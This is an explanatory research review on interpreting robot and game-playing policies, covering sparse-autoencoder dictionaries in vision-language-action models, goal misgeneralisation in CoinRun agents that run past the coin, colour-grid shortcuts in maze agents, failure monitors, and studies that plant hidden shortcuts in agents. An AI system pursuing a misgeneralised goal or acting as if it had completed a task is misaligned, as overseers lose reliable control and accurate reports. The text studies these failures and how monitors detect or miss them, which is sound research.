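s = −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r

P(general) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The table gives the results, added up over four layers of π0.5's backbone and five layers of OpenVLA.

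| Policy and recordings | Tasks | Entries | Classified as general |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 10 | 9,389 | 42 (0.4%) |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 40 | 7,175 | 188 (2.6%) |
| π0.5, DROID | 1,545 | 6,649 | 719 (10.8%) |

Memorised entries can still be readable. The researchers could interpret 95 of 120 random entries they inspected, including many that were active only in one type of scene. Some of the general entries also passed a test on the running robot. Strengthening an entry for lining up with an object made the robot hover above the object without picking it up, and strengthening one for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

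The classifier probably undercounts general entries. An entry that switches on once in every LIBERO episode gets −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51 before the two smaller terms, which is a probability of only 0.38 of being general. Swann and colleagues report two general entries that were misclassified as memorised. One marked the robot's starting pose in 73% of LIBERO episodes, and the formula gives it a probability of 0.27. The other, a DROID entry for grasping lids, was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mentioned a lid, and in 336 others. It was misclassified because lids are uncommon in the data and the entry stayed on for nearly the whole episode.

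The larger share for DROID fits their conclusion that varied training data produces more general entries, but the shares are not directly comparable because they fitted a separate classifier for DROID, with different weights. An entry with 1.5 onsets, 40% coverage, a peak of 0.1 and a relative run length of 0.1 gets a probability of 0.35 from the LIBERO classifier and 0.55 from the DROID one. But 40% coverage is harder to reach in DROID because its tasks have less in common, which would lower its share. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

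It is also unclear whether the policy or the SAE did the memorising. The OpenVLA dictionaries had 2,048 entries per layer and came from 428 episodes, so the SAE could use several entries for each episode. An entry active in only one kitchen also doesn't show that the policy memorised that kitchen, since the policy may just recognise it. A useful safeguard would be to repeat the analysis on episodes the policy never saw in training. The policy cannot have memorised those, so the share of narrow entries there would show how many to expect without memorisation by the policy.

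### Does averaging produce the memorised entries?

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the result depends on how Swann and colleagues built and named their dictionaries. Their own method, MIND, avoids the averaging and tests its names on new episodes.

Averaging over tokens is a plausible cause. Suppose a frame has 800 tokens, nearly all of them image patches. When the gripper closes, eight tokens change by 10 each, which moves the average by 8 × 10 / 800 = 0.1. A different tablecloth changes all 800 tokens by 1 each, which moves the average by 1. Training an SAE to reconstruct the averages will therefore favor features for the tablecloth, which differs between scenes but not within them.

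But MIND's results don't show that averaging was the cause. Ahmed and colleagues ran several comparisons in which they replaced one part of their method, but they didn't train the same SAE on averaged activations in any of these. MIND's OpenVLA dictionaries also had eight times as many entries and came from a different layer.

The numbers also conflict less than the argument implies. At new starting positions, each OpenVLA dictionary had 15 to 31 entries with reliable names for decisions and 13 to 28 with reliable names for states. That is at most 59 of 16,384 entries, or about 0.4%, the same share that Swann and colleagues classified as general. The two figures measure different things, because MIND cannot count a general entry that matches nothing on its list. But MIND mainly shows that general entries exist, which Swann and colleagues also found.

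Swann and colleagues tried a version with less averaging, which kept the words separate and reduced each camera image to one vector. Fewer than ten entries per layer showed signs of being general, and these often responded most strongly to words like "the" and "and". This suggests that averaging is not the whole explanation, although the image patches were still averaged.

π0.5 failed with the averaged SAE that Grant and colleagues trained, which shows that averaging can discard information a robot needs, but the effect varies between policies. In the same kind of test, averaging hardly changed the success rate of a smaller policy, SmolVLA (67.2% without averaging and 66.4% with it), and raised that of another, X-VLA, from 51% to 80%. The researchers did not measure how many entries were memorised.

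Other evidence of memorisation doesn't depend on an SAE. When Grant and colleagues transplanted activations into π0.5, it repeated a recorded path in a new scene, and when they told it not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. The policies therefore probably do memorise, but the evidence does not support any particular percentage of memorised entries. Measuring the effect of averaging would require training two dictionaries of the same size on the same layer, one with averaging and one without, and comparing their coverage.

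### Readable units from untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any concept found in it must come from its input, its architecture or the discovery method. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled SAE entry based on text that activated it. Using only this description, the model then judged whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the entry.

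In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions of entries from the trained and random networks scored about equally well. An easy test alone does not explain this result, because scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed the trained network a new random vector every time a word occurred.

Random layers scramble their input, but they scramble it in the same way each time. If the word "pot" always enters as the same vector, an SAE can find an entry for "pot" in a network that has never learned anything about pots. To tell such entries from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely an entry's activity spreads over different words. If pᵢ is the share of its activity that falls on word i, the spread is the entropy

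H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An entry that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay lower in the random ones, because their entries remained tied to one or a few words.

The same can happen in agents that receive images. Norton's Pong agents played well on top of image layers with random weights, so those layers must have preserved information about the ball's position. Ahmed and colleagues fitted linear probes to an untrained copy of π0.5 for the physical robot's task with the lid and pot. The typical AUROC was 0.87 in the backbone, which receives the images and joint positions, and 0.51, about chance, in the action expert. After training, both were above 0.99. A readable unit close to the input is therefore weak evidence of what the policy has learned.

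MIND passed a test of this kind, since its dictionary for an untrained OpenVLA yielded no reliable names and left 84% of its entries unused. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because individual words are rare and already meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Untrained copies of game-playing agents take almost no effort to make, so this comparison should be routine.

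A second comparison randomises the SAE instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs on a language model with either their encoders or their dictionary directions fixed at random values. In a softer version, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In a test of whether editing entries had precise effects on the model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. A successful intervention therefore does not prove that the SAE has found the network's own features.

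The softer version is less random than it sounds. If r is the starting direction and t is a real feature at right angles to it, the SAE may learn 0.8r + 0.6t, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to t. Some of the softer version's success may therefore come from what the SAE could still learn.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones. A shortcut that a policy uses only in unusual situations would be easy to miss for the same reason.

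### Misleading examples and chance matches

The frames that activate a unit most strongly can give a false impression of the rest. Suppose a unit is active in 1,000 frames, and the gripper is closing in all of the strongest 20 but only 230 of the other 980. The name "gripper closing" is then right for 25% of the frames, but someone who looked only at the strongest 20 would think it was always right.

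Swann and colleagues describe milder cases. One DROID entry was most active when the robot grasped chess pieces in one office, but it was also weakly active for chess boards elsewhere. An entry they interpreted as "open gripper over target" also switched on early in some episodes, when the gripper passed over other objects. They note on their project page that no theory guarantees that an entry corresponds to a single human concept. They therefore also check entries by steering the robot, but many entries with a clear pattern had little or no predictable effect on it.

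A better procedure is to sample frames from the whole range of an entry's activity, add frames in which it is inactive, and ask someone who knows only the proposed name to predict in which frames the entry is active.

Dictionary entries can also match concepts by chance. A dictionary with 16,384 entries and a list of 50 concepts give 819,200 possible pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the naming test by luck, about 82 would pass. Repeating the test on independent recordings should remove nearly all of these chance matches.

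Frames from the same episode are not independent. Suppose the target object is on the left in 30% of episodes. An entry that is active in only one episode has a 30% chance of matching "target on the left" perfectly, even if it is active in hundreds of frames. For an entry active in five unrelated episodes, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Among 16,384 such entries, about 40 would still match by chance. The number of separate episodes therefore matters much more than the number of frames. A comparison with shuffled labels should move each episode's labels to another episode as a block, because shuffling single frames would break up the long runs of similar frames within episodes and make the comparison too easy to pass.

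Some concept names hold on new recordings for almost any unit. In the lid-and-pot task, Ahmed and colleagues separately examined concepts that apply to a whole planned movement, such as an open hand. In the action expert, 61 dictionary entries had reliable names for such concepts, but so did 3,231 random directions, and the two groups covered about the same number of concepts. A single direction accounted for 34% of the variation in the action expert and perfectly predicted the command to the hand, so a random direction was likely to pick up some of that signal. Comparing each concept with random directions, as Ahmed and colleagues did, shows when a name would hold for almost any unit.

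### Concept values that carry extra information

Even an accurate name can hide part of what a unit tells the policy. In a concept bottleneck where a neural network estimates the concept values, each value is usually a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a Pong bottleneck has the single concept "ball above paddle", and training produces these values:

| Ball above agent's paddle | Enemy above agent's paddle | Concept value |
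|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 0.7 |
| no | yes | 0.3 |
| no | no | 0.1 |

The concept's value is always correct when rounded to yes or no, but a policy that moves up at 0.9 and 0.3 and down at 0.7 and 0.1 is following the enemy's paddle, which isn't in the vocabulary. This is called concept leakage, and it defeats the purpose of the bottleneck, which is to make the concepts show everything the action is based on. SCoBots avoid this form of leakage because they calculate their concepts from object positions with fixed formulas.

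*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Mahinpei and colleagues that challenged the assumption that a concept's vector matches what people mean by the concept. One check is to round the concept values before the policy receives them. If the agent then plays much worse, it was using the decimals, though perhaps for something harmless, such as how far the ball is above the paddle. Rounding limits leakage but doesn't rule it out, because a network can also make its errors in a pattern that the policy learns to use.

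Discovered units have a similar problem. MIND's monitor gives a separate weight to each of the many entries that share a name. If two entries named "bowl grasped" responded to different bowls, the monitor could use that difference while reporting only "bowl grasped". A researcher could measure this by replacing all the entries for a concept with the simulator's own label for it. If the monitor then missed more failures, the entries had been giving it information that their name doesn't convey.

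Information about the action can also leak into a dictionary entry named for a decision. The action expert in π0.5 starts with random numbers and refines them into a planned movement over several steps, each time taking its previous draft as input. On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that 57 to 59% of the variation at the last step was a copy of the movement being written. An entry named "hand closing next" may therefore partly reflect a draft in which the hand already closes. At the first step, when the draft is still noise, none of the entries' names held. Testing names at both the first and last steps helps to distinguish a decision from a copy of the movement.

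### Units that nobody can name

The easiest way to deal with an unreadable unit is to leave it out of the explanation, which is reasonable if the unit does nothing. Removing units one at a time is a poor way to check this, as the π0.5 backbone showed. In Grant and colleagues' tests, removing a single entry had no effect in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. A researcher could instead remove all the unnamed entries together. If the robot then fails, the named entries do not fully explain its behavior, however well each has been tested.

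Unnamed units can still be useful in a monitor. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts a robot policy's dictionary entries by whether they are more associated with successful runs or with a type of failure it calls state hallucination. This requires a record of how each run ended, but no list of concepts. Names may not be necessary for good detection, since MIND's monitor performed only as well as one that used the full activations.

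An alarm from an unnamed unit comes with no explanation. The unit may also track something that only coincides with failure. If most of the recorded failures happened with a red bowl, a unit that detects red will look like one that detects failure. Tests with other objects and other causes of failure would expose this.

Changing an unnamed unit is riskier than monitoring it. When Jin and colleagues edited entries on a physical robot, they kept the changes small because stronger ones could cause large movements and endanger people nearby.

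Schut and colleagues took a more ambitious approach with AlphaZero, teaching its concepts to people without naming them first. They represented each concept as a vector v in the network's activations and looked for the v that met the concept's defining constraints with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. They were mainly interested in the concepts behind plans, so they used both the network and AlphaZero's search through future moves.

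They then filtered the vectors for novelty by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games. As a simplified example, suppose activations have three numbers, human games vary only in the first two, and AlphaZero's games vary in all three. The directions found in human games can reproduce only the 0.6 in the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), so they miss 0.8² = 64% of its squared length. The directions found in AlphaZero's games can reproduce the whole vector, so it counts as novel.

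A novel vector could still be noise, so the researchers also tested whether it was teachable. They gave examples of the concept to another AI agent that did not know it, and kept the concept if learning it helped that agent with a related task. They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before.

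The study is small and compares the same players before and after, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Agreement with AlphaZero also doesn't prove that the players learned the concept in the vector, since another idea could lead to the same moves. Still, the method is one of the few that deliberately look for concepts people don't already have. Most naming methods favor familiar concepts, because a unit has to resemble something people already know to get a name.

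Teachability does not show that a concept is sound. Following the enemy's paddle in Pong would probably pass filters for both novelty and teachability, because people don't normally play that way and a student who copied it would beat the standard opponent. Pravetz's Go policy beat GnuGo without using the board, which shows that a policy can beat one opponent without understanding the game. A researcher would need to test the student against different opponents to detect this problem.

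### Omissions and wrong explanations

A vocabulary fixed in advance tends to fail by leaving concepts out. If "enemy" is missing from the list, a reader who thinks to check can see that the explanation doesn't cover the enemy. The explanation can also be wrong, as when a tree fitted to an existing network uses the ball in place of the enemy's paddle.

A wrong name for a discovered unit is hard to doubt. It may be supported by striking example frames, a good score on new recordings and an intervention that changed the robot's behaviour, but an untrained network, a random direction or a correlated concept can produce some or all of this evidence. People may also trust the name more because it seems to come from the agent rather than the designer's assumptions.

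In the task with the lid and pot, MIND's written notes often confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to place it, because entries for holding the lid briefly became active in attempts where the robot never grasped it. In a task where the robot stacked cups, the language model called only one or two of the eight successful attempts normal. An engineer who trusted these notes could spend weeks collecting new demonstrations of the wrong step. Given only an alarm, the same engineer would have checked the video. When a unit's name has not passed its checks, a monitor would do better to leave the unit unnamed and show the frames in which it was most and least active.

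## Whether discovery has exposed shortcuts that nobody was looking for

A discovery method deserves credit for a shortcut if it appeared in the discovered units before anyone had described it and researchers then confirmed it by changing the environment or the agent. The order matters because people who already know about a shortcut can usually find a unit that seems to fit it. The Pong shortcut doesn't qualify because researchers found it first by changing the opponent and later by using a list of named concepts.

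### The agent that runs past the coin

The best-known shortcut in a game-playing agent comes from CoinRun, a game where a character has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

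The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

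A little variety in training largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agents had learned instead. The PPO algorithm trains a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The researchers then let agents pass through the end wall. If the policy had learned to reach the wall, the agents should have stayed there, where the critic's estimate was highest. They reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went through it and kept moving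 right. The policy had apparently learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to predict high reward at the wall.

The researchers set out to demonstrate a kind of failure that earlier writers had predicted. They found it by guessing what might matter and changing it, in this case by moving the coin, rather than by inspecting discovered units.

### A coin factor in an agent that ignores the coin

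*Understanding RL Vision* had a chance to discover this shortcut two years earlier, when it applied NMF to a CoinRun agent and labeled one of the factors "Coin". When Langosco's group ran the same agent on levels with moved coins, it also ran past them, although its factors had looked like those of an agent that seeks coins.

The coin and the end wall always appeared together in the recordings. The list of factors also included "short left-facing wall" and "long left-facing wall", but nobody had a reason to single these out. One possible clue was that the agent's estimate of its chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall. The researchers concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin, but in hindsight, the wall may also have contributed.

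Repeating the factorisation on levels with moved coins gave a less clear result. Several factors responded to coins, but some also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may partly explain the difference.

A better candidate for a discovered shortcut comes from *Understanding RL Vision*, where the agent trained on only 100 levels appeared to use the background. This emerged from the factors, but the researchers did not report moving or erasing the background objects to confirm it. The agent did poorly on new levels, which shows that it had memorised something, but not that it relied on the background.

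### Does the agent represent the coin at all?

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a CoinRun agent could notice a misplaced coin and ask for help. When it asked, an expert agent that had trained with randomly placed coins chose the next move. The researchers tried triggering requests when the first agent was unsure of its move, when the screen looked unusual compared with training, and when the activation of its second-to-last layer did. None of these methods beat asking at random moments. An agent that asked when it was unsure mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.

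Trinh and colleagues trained two separate policies to decide when to ask for help, using levels with moved coins, to see how much better the requests could be. One policy received the raw screen, and the other received only the first agent's activation. The table shows how often each asked for help.

| Input | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's activation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

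The policy that saw the raw screen asked for help only when there was a coin. The other policy tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay, but its requests did not seem to depend on the coin's location. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

The evidence for this is indirect. Both policies led to better results than the expert achieved alone, so asking near ledges worked very well, and training gave the second policy little reason to pick up a faint signal from the coin. The ledges also don't fully explain the numbers. If coins often lie on ledges, we would expect more requests when a coin is present, not fewer. A more direct test would be to train a linear probe for the coin on levels with moved coins. The test should cover several layers, because a network could detect the coin early and discard that information before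 the second-to-last layer.

### What an ignored object leaves behind

If Trinh and colleagues are right, no discovery method could have found a coin unit in that layer. Such methods describe what an activation contains, so an agent that ignores the coin gives them nothing to find. The rule "move right" may not produce a unit either. In a network's last layer, the score for moving right has the form

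z = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the agent moves right by default, much of that tendency may come from b, which is the same in every frame and isn't part of the activation. A constant part of h could have the same effect, but k-means would miss it, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged. An SAE could absorb it into the decoder's constant. NMF might return a factor with about the same amount in every frame, which would be very hard to name.

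A researcher reading a discovered dictionary for a CoinRun agent will notice that the coin is missing only if they expect to find it. A vocabulary written in advance has an advantage here, because any designer would include "coin". Even if the researcher noticed the gap, it would not prove that the agent has no concept of the coin, because SAEs miss features and differ from run to run. The researcher would also have to fit a probe for the coin, or erase the coin from some frames and check whether the agent's action probabilities change.

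Omissions are easier to notice in a short, complete explanation. Danesh and colleagues came closest to discovering a shortcut nobody was looking for when they pruned finite-state machines until the machines could play Atari games without input from the screen. But they edited the machines and not the original networks, so the result doesn't show that those networks ignored the screen.

A decision tree can also be short enough to show what an agent has not learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a tree that controlled an agent in a small grid world, where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The researchers could tell from the tree that the agent had not learned to seek the goal in general. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, as they expected. A new tree trained with varied positions solved the changed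 levels. The researchers saw the problem in the tree before they tested for it, but they knew what to look for because the grid world exists to test for this type of failure.

### A preference for yellow that was not about yellow

A list of concepts written in advance is less helpful when the agent relies on one that people would not think to include. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

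In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the maze and found a different explanation. The network receives the screen as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. When the researchers offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. Others still preferred the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed.

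The likely reason is that some agents had learned to look for brightness in the green grid and others in the red grid. To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red and a green line. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line, so which grid the agents relied on explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

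Few designers would put "bright in the green grid" on a list of concepts. A discovery method might find a unit for it, but this is untested because Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not look inside the networks. If it did, people would probably name the unit "yellow line", because yellow lines would activate it in the training levels.

Rare shortcuts are harder still to anticipate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, gave each one 11 different choices between two objects, and applied clustering and outlier detection to the results. One of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while playing well. This is a form of discovery, but it relies on behaviour and can only reveal differences that show up in the 11 choices. Larger studies also rely on behaviour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers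 agents from over 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 changed environments.

### Do robots follow instructions or repeat movements?

Grant and colleagues asked whether robot policies act on the instruction and the object in front of them, or repeat a movement towards where the object used to be. The first version of their study used more than 25,000 runs on three policies, and the current version uses over 420,000 on six. They trained more than 520 SAEs, but their main findings on this question came from tests they had planned in advance.

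| Finding | Method |
|---|---|
| Activations from one task make the robot repeat that task's movements in another scene | Inserting recorded activations |
| Instructions matter most when the scene leaves the task unclear | Removing or changing the instruction |
| The activations still distinguish between types of instruction | Linear probes |
| Some dictionary entries are linked to manipulation concepts | SAEs, with concept labels |
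| Averaging activations ruins some policies and not others | SAEs, by replacing activations with reconstructions |

The tests with instructions show why the number of policies and tasks matters. The first version concluded that vision completely dominates language, but the current results are more mixed. On a group of tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly clear, an empty instruction lowered success only from 100% to 96% for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous movements, but from 91.0% to 31.6% for π0.5 and from 89.2% to zero for SmolVLA. On tasks where the scene leaves several goals open, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 98% to 12% and π0.5 from 92.6% to 5.8%. These policies therefore use the instruction, at least to work out which task to do.

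The SAEs could not have revealed an unexpected shortcut in the way Grant and colleagues used them. To find entries for a concept such as "bowl", they compared tasks that involve the concept with tasks that don't, using the score

score = d × q

Here d is the difference in an entry's average activity between the two groups of tasks, divided by its standard deviation, and q is the share of samples in which the entry is active. If an entry averages 3 in tasks with a bowl and 1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 2, then d is 1. If it is active in 40% of samples, its score is 0.4. The researchers need to know which tasks contain the concept before they can calculate the score, so the method finds entries for concepts they have already identified.

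The idea that the policies repeat old movements was not new either. Other researchers had shown that these policies often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The insertion test suggested a possible mechanism, and a control experiment supports it. In 200 runs, random directions of the same size as the real activations moved the robot towards the recorded task's path 45.5% of the time, which is about chance. The real activations did so almost always in π0.5, but only 52.1% of the time in SmolVLA and 57.0% in GR00T N1.5.

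However, the insertion test shows what the inserted activations encode, not what the policy does by itself. When Grant and colleagues moved an object in their physical robot experiment, the arm went to the old position only if they inserted the old activations. Otherwise it went to the new position, so that robot could adjust to where the object was. Grant and colleagues also note that the activations might encode positions relative to the rest of the scene instead of fixed positions in the workspace. They did not try moving the whole scene together, which would distinguish between these possibilities.

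### Entries that predict failure

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, from October 2026, comes closer to open-ended discovery. Its researchers recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten tasks, 51.6% of them successful, and looked for SAE entries that distinguish successes from failures. They used the outcome of each attempt but no list of concepts.

The entries together predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the full activations. An alarm is only useful if the robot can still recover, so the researchers also estimated a point of no return for each failure. They restored saved simulation states and let the policy continue four times from each. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment after which no continuation succeeded. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the entries and 0.65 for the full activations, with widely overlapping uncertainty intervals.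 At an intermediate alarm threshold, the monitor caught 55% of failures in time and raised false alarms in 25% of successful attempts.

To find entries linked to failure, the researchers counted the successes among the 30 attempts in which each entry was most active. For entry 480, only one of the 30 succeeded. These attempts came from four tasks, and the entry was typically most active when the arm had almost stopped near the object it was supposed to move. For entry 1578, which was active when the robot carried an object to a basket, 28 of the 30 succeeded.

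Three other entries also had just one success, but all 30 attempts for each came from a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove. The robot completed that task in only 6 of 50 attempts. A random 30 of those 50 would have about a 3% chance of including at most one success. So if 100 entries merely detected the moka pots, about three would seem this strongly linked to failure by chance.

Entry 480 is more convincing because it covers several tasks, but it may be a result of the failure and not its cause. The SAE reads the first layer of the network, averaged over the image, so the entry may just reflect how a stalled arm looks. The researchers say these entries are better understood as markers of success or failure than as causes. They did not change any entries while the robot was running, though the saved states would make this fairly easy. One could go back to just before entry 480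 rises, hold it at zero and see whether more of the continuations succeed.

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* does change the policy, but its researchers defined the failure first. In state hallucination, the robot acts as if it had achieved something it hasn't, for example by closing its gripper on thin air and then carrying nothing to the destination. The main score for linking an entry to this failure is

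s = H − (S + F)/2

where H, S and F are the entry's average peak activity in failures with hallucination, in successes and in other failures. An entry with averages of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 would score 0.6. Including the other failures helps to exclude entries that respond to any kind of failure.

The researchers then retrained OpenVLA and π0.5 to make high-scoring entries less active and entries linked to success more active. On average, the hallucination rate fell by 21.7 percentage points and task success rose by 22.1 points. This is good evidence that the entries are useful targets for training, but weaker evidence that they cause the hallucination, because retraining changes the policy's weights and could improve its behaviour in other ways. The researchers also already knew which failure they wanted to remove, so they did not discover it through the entries.

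### Planting a shortcut on purpose

To compare discovery fairly with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, researchers would plant a shortcut in some agents, keep it secret from the people examining them, and count how often each approach reveals it. No study appears to have done this for game-playing agents or robot policies, so there are no detection rates to compare.

Some studies cover part of the procedure. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) plants shortcuts in language-model agents that can search the web or run Python code. The training set contains 500 factual questions that call for a search and 500 mathematics problems that call for Python. The researchers add a cue to all the questions of one type, so an agent can learn to choose its tool by the cue instead of the question. They train a separate agent for each cue so they can attribute differences in tool choice to that cue. The same design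 would work for testing discovery methods.

Other studies test whether explanations help people understand agents with known differences. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) asked people without machine learning expertise to assess a normal and a deliberately flawed Space Invaders agent, with and without explanations. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) asked people to work out the strategies of three Pacman agents. Both used counterfactual explanations, which show how a game screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. Neither study compared discovered units with a list of concepts.

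The closest test comes from image classification. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), participants used several kinds of explanation to judge models, and some of the models relied on a planted signal. When participants didn't know about the signal, none of the explanations led them to conclusively reject the faulty models. When they did know, only those using TCAV rejected a faulty model. TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user supplies through example images, so it helped only participants who already knew which concept to test.

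In a test of discovery methods, examiners could find a unit without recognising that it reflects a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that deciding which features are spurious is difficult without knowledge of the subject. The test should therefore count a shortcut as detected only if the examiners say what the agent relies on and why that is a problem.

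CoinRun would be a good first test. Agents that train with the coin fixed at the end learn the shortcut, while agents that train with coins spread over the last 20% of the level do not, even though their training levels look much alike. Examiners could receive 20 agents of each kind without knowing which is which. Flagging 15 of the agents with the shortcut, a 75% detection rate, would mean little if the examiners also flagged 12 of the others. One group of examiners could use discovered units, another a vocabulary that includes the coin, and a third a vocabulary that leaves it out. The maze agents would make a harder second test, since hardly anyone would think to list a single colour grid as a concept.
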